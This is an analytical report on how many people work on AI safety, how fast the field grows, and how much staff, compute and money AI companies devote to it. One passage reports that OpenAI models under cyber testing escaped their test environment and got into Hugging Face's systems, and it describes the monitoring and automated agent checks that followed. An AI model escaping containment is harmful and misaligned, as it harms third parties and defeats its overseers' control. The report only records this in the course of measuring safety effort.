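Omissions all make the count too low. The only Chinese entry on the technical list is a group of ten at Peking University, although the researcher who corrected the Berkeley figure pointed to a Beijing institute with "AI safety" in its web address. The same researcher thought the missing academics outnumbered the people the roster wrongly included. On the policy side, the number of researchers who tag themselves "AI governance" on Google Scholar rose from 45 in 2022 to over 300 in 2025. Many of them presumably work on issues that have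 little to do with catastrophe, but the whole non-technical list has only about 500 people, including campaigners and civil servants.

Another commenter used the earlier estimates to gauge the undercount. McAleese's 2022 model put the number of technical researchers in 2016 below 50, while the 2025 model put it above 100. The commenter reasoned that if each revision finds people who were missed earlier, the current figure is probably too low by 50 to 100 per cent. McAleese agreed that the new list covered more organisations but gave a second reason for the difference. The 2022 model assumed that every organisation had started with one person and grown steadily, whereas the 2025 model assigned each organisation its present staff from the day it was founded. That inflates the figures for past years without adding any newly found people, so a correction of 50 to 100 per cent is probably too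 large.

Recounting the roster under different rules shows how much the total changes. The recount below starts from the first published version.

| Rule | Technical | Non-technical | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first published | 620 | 489 | 1,109 |
| Known errors corrected | 612 | 470 | 1,082 |
| Stricter definition | 549 | 376 | 925 |
| Technical staff raised by 50–100% | 918–1,224 | 470 | 1,388–1,694 |

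The second row combines the two Apart entries into a single entry of 30, lists the Center for Human-Compatible AI at 18 and the Leverhulme Centre at 6, and uses the correct sum of the rows.

The stricter row starts from those corrected figures and removes 63 FTEs at organisations that mainly train, house or fund other people: the training programme MATS, the research centres Constellation and LISA, and Open Philanthropy. It then counts only a quarter of the staff at six institutions with a broad remit: CSET, the European AI Office, the Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now and two centres at Stanford. That fraction comes from the Leverhulme employee, who expected a similar share at other broad groups and named Ada Lovelace, but nobody has checked it for the other five. Counting all 50 of the European AI Office's staff would raise the strict total to about 960.

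The last row applies the commenter's estimate of the undercount to the corrected technical figure. Correcting the known errors barely changes the total. The choice of who counts as working on AI safety changes it by about 160 people, and the guess about how many people were missed changes it by 300 to 600.

### Where "a few thousand" comes from

80,000 Hours raises the 1,100 to "a few thousand" to account for groups that don't use the AI safety label. Those groups are a good reason to go higher, but it's unclear how much higher. When a reader asked whether anyone had analysed the numbers, Todd, the organisation's co-founder, said that 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of prediction, but that they were still unpublished. For the risk that AI systems pursue the wrong goals, he was "pretty confident it's thousands rather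 than tens of thousands" from knowing the organisations in the field. He added that many other major risks got less attention.

The organisation's career guide gives a lower figure. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* puts the number of people working on AI alignment and control at "probably around 1,000", and gives numbers in the tens for many other risks from AI. Alignment and control is only part of what people could do about advanced AI, so the two figures could both be right. But a thousand people plus several groups of a few dozen is well short of "a few thousand", and the rest would have to come from larger areas such as general AI policy, security or the prevention of misuse. Because the forecasts are unpublished, the higher figure rests on the judgement of well-informed people, and outsiders can't check it the way they checked McAleese's table.

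The published figures, with their definitions, are these:

| Date | Estimator | Who counts | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 80,000 Hours | People working on how to make AI safe | Under 100 | None |
| August 2022 | Hilton | Direct work on existential risk, from AI Watch alone | 300 | 100–1,500 |
| September 2022 | McAleese | Full-time research on existential risk | 400 | None for the total |
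| January 2023 | Hilton | Direct work on existential risk, from three sources | 400 | 200–1,000 |
| January 2023 | Hilton | Complementary roles | 770–800 | 2–2,357 |
| September 2025 | McAleese | Staff of organisations that work on AI safety | 1,100 | None |
| 2026 | 80,000 Hours, career guide | Alignment and control only | Around 1,000 | None |
| 2026 | 80,000 Hours | People focused on the most important risks from advanced AI | A few thousand | None |

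### The missing count for 2026

No comparable count seems to exist for 2026. A review of the field's hiring needs that spring covered the posts and documents its author could find from about the previous three years. It identified Hilton's 2023 estimate as the latest high-quality one and listed a reliable 2026 headcount among the information that somebody should publish.

The same review contains indirect evidence that 1,100 is now out of date. It forecast that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026, and that a few hundred more would finish programmes in policy and governance. These are short training programmes, some people attend more than one, and nobody knows how many graduates find jobs. MATS reports that 80 per cent of its pre-2025 participants went on to work on AI safety, but it is one of the most selective programmes. Even if one research fellow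 in five got a new post in the field, that would add 400 to 500 people in a year, before subtracting those who left.

Some individual entries look out of date as well. The roster lists 15 people at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. According to the hiring review, the organisation's technical AI safety team tripled its headcount within a year, so 15 is probably now too low.

The 2025 roster probably undercounts people working on AI safety, partly because overcounts are easier to catch than omissions. The table is public, so an employee can dispute an entry that is too high, as the Leverhulme researcher did. A university group that never calls its work AI safety is not listed, and its members may never see the table.

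How far the roster undercounts the field depends on the definition. For direct work on existential risk alone, its inclusion of broad institutes and training programmes offsets many of its omissions, and roughly 900 to 1,100 FTEs seems reasonable for September 2025. If the field includes anyone whose main job is to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, including academics and company staff whom the roster missed, 1,400 to 1,700 is a better guess for that date. Under this broader definition, a total of two or three thousand by late 2026 would imply fast hiring or large groups that nobody has listed, and either is plausible. A total in the tens of thousands would have to include most of the engineers who make AI products reliable.

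## How fast is the field growing?

Growth from about 400 people in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025 is 40 per cent a year. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese, who made both counts, reports slower growth: 24 per cent a year for technical organisations, 21 per cent for technical FTEs, and about 30 per cent for both non-technical organisations and non-technical FTEs. A field doubles in about two years at 40 per cent annual growth, but takes more than three and a half at 21 per cent. Most of the difference comes from how McAleese filled in the years for which nobody had a count.

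### Turning a roster into a growth rate

McAleese's roster gives only each organisation's founding year and current staff, so McAleese used the current staff figure for every year since the founding. Counted this way, the corrected technical roster totals 50 FTEs in 2010, 154 in 2020 and 604 in 2025.

The next step is to find the steady growth rate that best matches those totals. If a field starts with N₀ people and grows by a fraction g each year, then after t years it has

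N(t) = N₀ × (1 + g)^t

Taking logarithms turns this curve into a straight line, log N(t) = log N₀ + t × log(1 + g), whose slope gives g. The best-fitting line through the sixteen yearly totals from 2010 to 2025 has a slope of about 0.19 in natural logarithms. Since e^0.19 is about 1.21, g is 21 per cent, the figure McAleese published.

The 30 per cent for non-technical work is harder to interpret, because McAleese fitted a straight line to the headcounts themselves. A straight line adds the same number of people every year, so its percentage growth keeps falling, and the 30 per cent can only be some kind of average. For example, adding 50 people a year is 50 per cent growth for a field of 100 but 10 per cent for a field of 500.

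### What backdating does to the curve

A reader who remembered at most 30 people working on existential risk from AI in 2015 thought McAleese's figure of about 50 was too high. McAleese agreed and gave Google DeepMind as an example. The roster lists 30 safety FTEs there today, so the curve includes all 30 from 2010, the year the company started.

Backdating makes growth look too slow because it inflates the early totals. Suppose a field has two organisations, one started in 2015 and the other in 2022. Each began with one person and hired three more every year, so in 2025 they have 31 and 10 people.

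| Year | Real total | Backdated total |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1 | 31 |
| 2020 | 16 | 31 |
| 2022 | 23 | 41 |
| 2025 | 41 | 41 |

This field actually grew by 21 per cent a year between 2020 and 2025, but the backdated totals show growth of 6 per cent a year. They show no growth after 2022, because nobody started a new organisation after that and the method misses hiring at existing ones.

The same comparison works on the real roster. The table below shows what the size of the field in 2022 would have been under each assumption, beside the number McAleese actually counted that year. The 2025 totals are 604 technical and 489 non-technical FTEs, from the published tables. (That the second row has 158 twice is a coincidence.)

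| Basis for the 2022 figure | Technical, 2022 | Growth a year to 2025 | Non-technical, 2022 | Growth a year to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present staff since founding | 386 | 16% | 294 | 18% |
| Steady growth from one person | 158 | 56% | 158 | 46% |
| McAleese's count at the time | 300 | 26% | 100 | 70% |

For technical work, the count of 300 falls between the two reconstructions, which is reassuring. But about 80 of those 300 were independent researchers or members of groups not on the list, and the 2025 roster has no row for such people. Leaving them out raises growth to 40 per cent a year, which is probably too high, since some of them presumably now work for groups on the 2025 list. The 2025 search was also more thorough, which makes growth look faster than it was. The 2025 roster includes 39 technical organisations that already existed in 2022, when McAleese listed about 20. A range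 of 20 to 40 per cent a year seems fair.

The 70 per cent growth rate for non-technical work is less believable. The 2022 count of 100 is lower than either reconstruction, which suggests that the 2022 list left out many people whom the 2025 list would have included. Some entries also changed for reasons that had little to do with hiring, such as the Leverhulme Centre's rise from 4 to 25. Still, organisations that started after 2022 have 195 of the 489 non-technical FTEs. If older organisations hired nobody, adding those 195 to the original 100 gives growth of 43 per cent a year. That may also be too high, because a quarter of the 195 work at the European AI Office, which has a broad remit.

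McAleese's 2022 model predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, about 20 per cent below the 604 on the corrected roster. The model's growth rate, 28 per cent a year, was about right. The prediction was low because the fitted curve gave only about 230 people for 2022, when McAleese's own count was 300. Starting from 300, growth of 28 per cent a year would have given 629.

### Is growth already slowing?

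One commenter thought the 2025 points made the curves look S-shaped, with fast growth levelling off. McAleese replied that it was only September, so the data lacked organisations that would start later in the year. The founding dates in the roster can be used to check how much of the apparent levelling off this explains.

| Year | Technical organisations started | Their staff today | Backdated total | Growth on previous year |
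|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 9 | 110 | 264 | 71% |
| 2022 | 14 | 122 | 386 | 46% |
| 2023 | 10 | 136 | 522 | 35% |
| 2024 | 15 | 83 | 580 | 11% |
| 2025, to September | 5 | 24 | 604 | 4% |

Five new organisations in about nine months is roughly seven a year, less than half the number for 2024, so the incomplete year explains only part of the drop. New groups are also hard to find by searching the web, since a team of three may not have a website for months.

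The slowdown in staff numbers is even weaker evidence. An organisation that started in 2024 has had a year to hire, while one from 2021 has had four, and backdating counts all the older one's later recruits as if they had joined in 2021. The curve would therefore flatten over its last few points even if organisations started and grew at a constant rate. The 2024 total also excludes 25 people from three groups that the roster marks as closed. Only another count could show whether growth has slowed.

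Job advertisements give little sign that growth is slowing. *AIS Hiring Snapshot*, an undated tally from organisations' own recruitment systems, found 69 open roles at eight organisations, including 24 at Goodfire and 12 at Apollo Research. McAleese's 2025 roster lists 29 staff at Goodfire and 19 at Apollo Research, so filling every post would enlarge each by more than half.

### Fellowships and the people they bring in

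Most newcomers to technical safety research now arrive through fellowships, which usually pay participants and pair each one with a mentor. These programmes have grown fast. MATS, the best known, had 446 fellows in its first four years, or about 110 a year. It has since moved to three cohorts a year (MATS, 2026), each with around 120 places, so a full year could now produce about 360 fellows.

Applications far exceed places. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) reports that, of 2,203 applicants for the summer 2026 cohort, 1,991 passed the first screen, 804 reached the stage at which mentors choose, 189 were ranked by at least one mentor and 126 (5.7 per cent) received offers. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) gives acceptance rates of 3 to 10 per cent for selective full-time programmes and about 1.6 per cent for Anthropic's. The hiring review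 that forecast 2,000 to 2,500 fellowship graduates for 2026 put the rate at many programmes below 3 per cent.

These rates are per application, and one person can apply to several programmes. If decisions were independent, someone who applied to five programmes that each accept 3 per cent would have about a 14 per cent chance of at least one place. Programmes look for similar things, so the real odds vary widely from person to person. The totals also overstate how many people are trying to get in, because they count each attempt separately.

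The field can't triple in a year, as it would if all the forecast graduates were added to the roster of 1,100, partly because some people do more than one fellowship. Clay, in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, examined 647 LinkedIn profiles of people from nine late-stage fellowships and found that 21.5 per cent had done at least one other fellowship. About 11 per cent had done another one afterwards. At that rate, 2,000 to 2,500 graduations would leave roughly 1,800 to 2,200 people looking for their next step outside the fellowships.

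Clay estimated that about 80 per cent of these alumni still work in AI safety, the same share MATS reports for its own. Eighty per cent of 1,800 to 2,200 people would be 1,440 to 1,760 new workers, more than the whole 2025 roster. But Clay's sample contains only people who mention the fellowship on LinkedIn, and those who left the field have less reason to mention it. MATS (2026) describes a similar bias in its own alumni survey, whose 123 respondents chose to take part and tended to be engaged and successful. Clay also said he had judged by eye who counted as working in AI safety. He estimated that about 30 of the 647 worked at frontier AI companies outside the safety teams, where some may be doing capabilities work.

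Some alumni already worked in the field before their fellowship, so they don't add to its size when they return. Employers may not have enough suitable jobs for the rest. De Santis (2026), describing 80,000 Hours' headhunting service, reports 187 searches for 79 organisations in one quarter. If every search led to one hire and the pace held, that would make about 750 hires a year, some of them people moving between safety organisations. Only 11 of the 69 roles in the hiring snapshot stated a minimum amount of experience, but the median for those was four years, so few fellows would qualify for them.

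Still, if a field of 1,100 lost a tenth of its people each year, it would need 550 new people to grow by 40 per cent in a year. If all of them came from the fellowships, they would be a little over a quarter of the 2,000 departing fellows. So the fellowships could sustain fast growth even with a success rate far below 80 per cent.

### Growth in capabilities work

One reader of McAleese's analysis guessed that the capabilities workforce was growing by 30 to 40 per cent a year, faster than technical safety. The reader based this on OpenAI's growth from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, smaller but still rapid growth at Anthropic and DeepMind, and a doubling of machine-learning papers roughly every two years, or 41 per cent a year. The comparison used the backdated safety growth rates of 21 to 24 per cent. If technical safety is growing by anywhere from 20 to 40 per cent a year, the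 difference could be small or absent.

Company headcounts have grown much faster than either. Pasricha reported in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* that Anthropic grew from 85 to 300 people during 2023, and OpenAI from 375 in February to 770. By March 2026 OpenAI had about 4,500 staff and planned to have about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Fortune (2026). OpenAI's headcount therefore more than doubled each year, on average, between February 2023 and March 2026.

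These figures are rough. Epoch AI's *AI companies* takes staff numbers from company statements and press reports, and warns that they aren't measured consistently. For example, OpenAI's total includes support staff whose equivalents at Google may fall outside the AI division. Staff numbers are also reported so irregularly that Epoch AI had to assume hiring had continued at the previous six months' pace when it calculated revenue per employee.

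A bigger problem is that most of the new employees don't build models. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) found that research made up 12 per cent of open roles at Anthropic and 7 per cent at OpenAI in March 2026. If OpenAI's planned 3,500 recruits matched its advertisements, about 245 would be researchers, and some of those would work on safety. Even so, OpenAI alone would be hiring two fifths as many researchers in one year as there are people on McAleese's entire technical roster. The calculation is crude, because one advertisement can lead to ten hires or none, and it leaves out engineers who build training infrastructure.

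Total headcount therefore exaggerates the growth of capabilities research, but nobody has published a count of capabilities researchers that would show by how much. The reader's estimate of 30 to 40 per cent is plausible but is based mostly on papers. Staff numbers may also be a poor measure of how fast capabilities work is growing, because Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that spending on computing grows about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic.

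### After September 2026

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in a public post that accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) reported that the post had 159 million views. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) described a surge of attention that grew when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown.

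Some of this probably reached the fellowships, but no programme seems to have published application figures that show it. The timing also makes the effect hard to measure. MATS closed applications for its winter 2027 cohort on 6 September, days before the post. ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, closed on 13 September, and LASR Labs in London on 20 September, so many of their applicants had probably already decided to apply. GovAI's round for summer 2027 ran until 22 November, so its figures should show the effect more clearly.

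New programmes have opened since, including a paid residency at Anthropic for experienced technical leaders and a fellowship for senior security professionals. Organisers usually need months to plan and fund a programme, so what happened in September probably had little effect on these. Applications to MATS for summer 2027 will be directly comparable with the 2,203 for summer 2026, although any rise might have happened anyway. Any effect on the number of people in safety jobs would come later, after the 2027 MATS fellows finish and look for work.

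## How much staff, computing power and money do AI companies put into safety?

AI companies rarely disclose how many people they employ on safety, and even less about what the work costs. When the Future of Life Institute asked nine developers about their safety teams in 2026, the only number it received was Z.ai's "10+". The two main outside estimates of safety staff at the leading companies differ by a factor of four. Spending is harder to estimate, because most of it probably goes on computing power, or "compute", and companies have only begun to publish how they divide it.

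The institute's grades are a poor substitute for these numbers. In July 2026, according to Axios, Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI dropped from fourth place to seventh. The institute also found that the largest companies had weakened important safety commitments. But the quality of a safety policy doesn't show how many people worked on it, so nobody can work out the size of a team from a grade.

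### Two counts of safety staff

In a March 2026 Bloomberg column, Olson gave what she called a rough estimate of staffing at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. She counted about 373 people working full-time on safety among more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4 per cent, according to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary of the column. Mentat says she did not disclose her counting method or define "safety role". The 373 could therefore include alignment researchers, policy staff, people who attack a model to find its weaknesses and people who deal with abusive users.

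McAleese's September 2025 roster lists 40 full-time equivalents at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, for a total of 85. Olson's total is 4.4 times as large.

Hiring between the two dates can explain only a little of this. If the group of 85 had grown by 40 per cent a year, the highest growth rate in the range for technical safety work, it would have had about 100 people by March 2026.

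The definitions probably explain much more. McAleese counted only teams that worked full-time on technical safety or interpretability, and said the figures might be too low because the companies were growing quickly and many other employees might work on safety some of the time. McAleese also relied on research agendas and published work, which misses people whose work rarely leads to a paper, such as those who test models in the weeks before release.

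Most of the disagreement is over OpenAI, where Mentat estimates about 200 safety staff and McAleese estimates 15. Mentat gives xAI two or three. If Olson's total includes Mentat's figures for both companies, about 170 people remain for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together, compared with McAleese's 70. OpenAI would then account for 185 of the 288-person difference between Olson's and McAleese's totals.

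The two totals would match if, for each person on a full-time alignment or interpretability team, three or four others tested models for dangerous abilities, blocked abusive accounts or wrote safety policy. That seems quite possible. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, so OpenAI probably needs far more staff for that daily work than for research on future systems.

Both counts leave out part-time work. If 500 engineers each spent a tenth of their time on safety, they would add 50 FTEs, more than McAleese's figure for any of the three companies.

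McAleese's figure of 85 is the better starting point for estimating how many people research ways to keep control of advanced AI. It is probably low, and 100 to 200 seems a reasonable guess for early 2026. Olson's figure of 373 is closer to the number of people with any kind of safety job, but how close is unclear without her definition.

Her 3.4 per cent also depends on who else works at these companies. If only a quarter of the 11,000 employees did research, the same 373 would be nearly 14 per cent of the researchers. Safety staff's share of the whole workforce will fall if companies mainly hire salespeople. Epoch AI found that sales and related roles rose from 18 to 28 per cent of OpenAI's job openings in a year. OpenAI has about 200 safety staff among 4,500 employees and would need roughly 155 more to keep the same proportion at its planned size of 8,000.

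### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI made the best-documented promise of resources for safety by an AI company, but reportedly failed to keep it. In July 2023 it set up its Superalignment team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems far more intelligent than people. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by that July, for use over the four years.

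The promise didn't cover compute that OpenAI would acquire later, so it was smaller than it sounded. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute grew about threefold a year. If its capacity grew as fast, a fifth of the July 2023 total would have been about 7 per cent of the total a year later, 2 per cent after two years and 0.7 per cent after three. OpenAI also didn't specify how much of the promised compute the team would get each year, so it could have delivered most of it at the end.

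Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to 20 per cent, and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. The report relied on anonymous sources, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have published figures that would confirm or refute it. But Leike, who resigned that month, said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). Sutskever resigned too, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

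More people left over the summer, including John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April, told Goldman about 30 people had worked on the long-term safety of very advanced AI and only about 16 remained. He made this count from outside the company, though he still had friends there. He thought people had given up one by one as the company turned towards products. OpenAI's spokesperson defended the company's safety record and its scientific approach to risk.

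The field shrank by less than the number of departures. Lazzaro (2024) suggested that distrust of OpenAI's leadership might be helping Anthropic to recruit, and Leike did join Anthropic. Some who stayed at OpenAI continued similar work on other teams. Goldman also noted that OpenAI had other staff who worked on the safety of its current models, so it could have had 16 people in its long-term safety group and 200 safety staff under a broader definition.

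Nobody has published a repeat of Kokotajlo's count. McAleese's estimate of 15 for September 2025 is close to Kokotajlo's 16, which suggests that OpenAI had not rebuilt the group by then. But McAleese was judging from published research, and the match may be partly luck. OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, after 16 months. According to *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight*, a post on the commentary blog Intelligibberish, the team had seven people, and OpenAI moved them to other jobs in the company. The team's former leader, Josh Achiam, became "chief futurist".

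News of this kind is a weak guide to staff numbers, because outsiders hear about a team's closure more often than about ordinary hiring. *OpenAI Fills Safety Job Listed at $555,000 With Anthropic Hire* (2026) reports that OpenAI recruited its new head of preparedness, who leads its work on severe risks from its models, from Anthropic. The hire added one person to OpenAI's safety staff but left the field's total unchanged. Anthropic has also lost senior people, including Mrinank Sharma, who led its Safeguards Research team until February 2026. In October David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit too. He argued that AI companies should run like nuclear plants, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. Resignations like his may reveal a lot about a company's priorities, but each one reduces its staff by only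 one person.

These are the published figures for company safety teams:

| Date | Company | Who counts | People | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the 2024 departures | OpenAI | Long-term safety staff | About 30 | Goldman |
| August 2024 | OpenAI | Long-term safety staff | About 16 | Goldman |
| September 2025 | OpenAI | Full-time technical safety | 15 | McAleese |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | Full-time technical safety | 40 | McAleese |
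| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Full-time technical safety | 30 | McAleese |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | Undefined | About 200 | Mentat |
| March 2026 | xAI | Undefined | 2 or 3 | Mentat |
| March 2026 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI | Undefined | About 373 | Mentat |
| July 2026 | Z.ai | Immediate product safety | "10+" | Future of Life Institute |

### Computing power in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI code. Internal tests then suggested that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in OpenAI's own safety rules. OpenAI responded by monitoring its riskiest work more closely. The new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the work it covers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring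 adds about 20% compute overhead*). OpenAI said it would not charge customers for this. The figure, which appeared in August 2026, is unrelated to the 20 per cent in the 2023 pledge.

The effect on OpenAI's total bill depends on how much of the company's compute the system covers. The overhead is 2 per cent of the total if the system covers a tenth of the compute, and 10 per cent if it covers half.

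Estimates also depend on whether monitoring counts as safety spending. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* treats it as one of several safeguards, along with tighter security for research systems and more alignment research. Companies need monitoring to use their current models without accidents, while alignment research is meant to produce models that need less monitoring. Estimates of whether the long-term problem is getting enough attention should probably count the two separately.

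OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error, on its latest models for two weeks, and it put its largest planned training run on hold. Through lost sales or a lost lead over rivals, such delays may cost a company more than its safety salaries do, but counts of staff or chips don't include them.

In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on how it uses compute. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes three measures: how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates compute. Anthropic included compute because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as quoted in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026). An inspector can check how many chips a company has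 and what runs on them more easily than how its employees spend their time. Anthropic also plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations to monitor such figures.

The compute data cover a single week, 13 to 20 July 2026. That is a short sample, because large training runs can last for months, and safety's share of compute will look small during a run and larger after it ends. Anthropic warned against treating the share as a measure of total effort, because safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) from IT之家. A researcher studying how an existing model deceives people might use a few dozen chips for a month, while the team training its successor uses tens of thousands.

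Outside estimates can't yet provide a better figure. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes a method for estimating how much compute each of five large developers uses for research and development and how much for inference (running finished models for users). Safety research is part of research and development, so the method doesn't estimate it separately.

The definition of safety research would matter much more if governments began to regulate its share of compute. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research that outsiders can inspect. In Gan's economic model, a company divides a fixed stock of compute among capabilities research, safety research and service to customers, so any increase for safety must come from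 one of the other two. Taking it from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive, but taking it from capabilities research delays them, which gives safety researchers more time and makes customers wait longer for better models. A legal minimum would also give companies a reason to relabel ordinary work as safety research, which would be easy to do with training on human feedback.

AI now does part of the safety work, so the figures for staff and compute are also becoming harder to separate. IT之家 reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its AI agents in August 2026 and found that an automated monitor had blocked about one in 47,000. A second system checks work afterwards and flags around 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people review only the 50 or so with the highest priority. A headcount would cover only the work of those reviewers, which is a very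 small part of the checking.

By Anthropic's measure, its model Claude led about 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. If safety research has changed at a similar pace, 40 safety researchers with enough compute may get much more done in late 2026 than 40 did a year earlier.

### An estimate of the money

Companies' accounts are unlikely to show how much they spend on safety. American accounting rules require a company to report its total spending on research and development, but not its safety spending separately. Anthropic, which is preparing to sell shares to the public, filed its prospectus in October 2026. Its *Form S-1* (2026) gives the company's legal purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read the document in detail and thought it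 played down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay real costs for safety (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). A company trying to attract investors has a reason to play these down, whatever it spends on safety.

A rough estimate is still possible for Anthropic, and the sum is simple:

safety spending = (safety staff × cost per person) + (safety's share of compute × total spending on compute)

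The inputs are partly guesses, so the table below gives a low, a middle and a high value for each.

- **Staff.** The low value is McAleese's 40. The high value is 170, the number that Olson's total seems to leave for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together, so it is almost certainly too high for Anthropic alone.
- **Cost per person.** OpenAI listed its head of preparedness job at $555,000. Most safety staff are less senior, but the listed salary leaves out shares, payroll taxes and office costs. The range here is $500,000 to $2 million.
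- **Total compute.** Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. It was $433 million in the whole of 2023.
- **Safety's share of compute.** The range of 1 to 10 per cent is an assumption. The top is half of what OpenAI promised its Superalignment team and reportedly never came close to providing.

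| Anthropic, yearly rate in late 2026 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | 40 | 80 | 170 |
| Cost per person | $0.5 million | $1 million | $2 million |
| Staff cost | $20 million | $80 million | $340 million |
| Safety's share of compute | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| Compute cost | $400 million | $1.2 billion | $4 billion |
| **Total** | **$0.4 billion** | **$1.3 billion** | **$4.3 billion** |

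Compute makes up more than 90 per cent of the total in every column. One percentage point of Anthropic's compute costs about $400 million a year, enough to pay 400 people $1 million each, which is more people than Olson counted at all four companies. Doubling or halving the headcount therefore barely changes the total, which varies almost in proportion to the share of compute that goes to safety. Readers who prefer Anthropic's own split for the week in July can use that percentage instead, after checking whether it is a share of all the company's compute or only of its research compute.

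The estimate for all four companies is much weaker. Staff would cost between about $40 million (McAleese's 85 people at $500,000) and $750 million (Olson's 373 at $2 million), with a middle value of $180 million (180 people at $1 million). If OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI together spend twice as much on compute as Anthropic and devote half as large a share of it to safety, they would add as much safety compute as Anthropic alone. There is little evidence for either assumption, except that Anthropic ranks first in the Future of Life Institute's index and xAI shows little sign of having a safety team. Under these assumptions, the four-company total would be about $0.8 billion, $2.6 billion or $8.7 billion a year in the low, middle and high cases.

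The low end is more believable than the high end. Anthropic has warned that safety research needs relatively little compute, which suggests a small share, and a group of 85 to 373 people would struggle to use $8 billion of computing power in a year on research alone. Even at the middle value, each of the 180 people would account for over $13 million of compute. If Anthropic's share is 1 per cent and the other companies' shares are no higher, the four together spend roughly $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year, including staff.

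Monitoring could raise these totals considerably. If a company with Anthropic's $40 billion compute bill applied monitoring like OpenAI's to a tenth of its computing, the 20 per cent overhead on that $4 billion would be $800 million, twice the low estimate for Anthropic's safety research.

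## What share of published AI research is about safety?

About 8 per cent of the papers that two leading machine-learning conferences accepted in 2026 were about safety. Among all English-language AI articles from 2019 to 2024, the share was about 3 per cent. The gap is smaller than it looks because the figures cover different years and very different sets of papers.

Papers are in some ways easier to count than people. Conferences publish full lists of the papers they accept, with authors and their employers, so anyone can calculate safety's share and do the same for earlier years. Counting papers also includes academics who are missing from lists of organisations. But it requires classifying each paper by topic, and language models now do this because there are tens of thousands of papers.

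### Three conferences since 2019

Machine-learning researchers publish much of their best work at conferences, and the most important general ones are ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. In 2026 a team with a grant from BlueDot Impact used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to classify all 55,794 papers that the three had accepted since 2019, based on their titles and abstracts. There were four classes: safety, meaning risks from the most advanced systems and from models that pursue the wrong goals; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The model classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2 per cent, as safety.

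| Year | Safety papers | Safety's share | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

Safety's share rose about 25-fold in seven years. The biggest jump came in 2024, when the number of safety papers more than tripled while the conferences grew by about a third. ChatGPT may have contributed to that jump, since it came out in November 2022 and a doctoral student who changed topic because of it would probably have published in 2024. Some of the rise may also come from how the safety class is defined. Few systems in 2019 were advanced enough to raise the risks it covers, so the model may have labeled much of that year's work on unreliable image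 classifiers as reliability.

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, got almost the same curve from a wider set of conferences. They classified 69,290 papers from ten venues, including the same three, and found that the share about safety rose from 0.5 per cent in 2020 to 1.5 per cent in 2023, 4.0 per cent in 2024 and 6.4 per cent in 2025. In 2025 safety papers overtook ethics papers, by 1,282 to 1,213.

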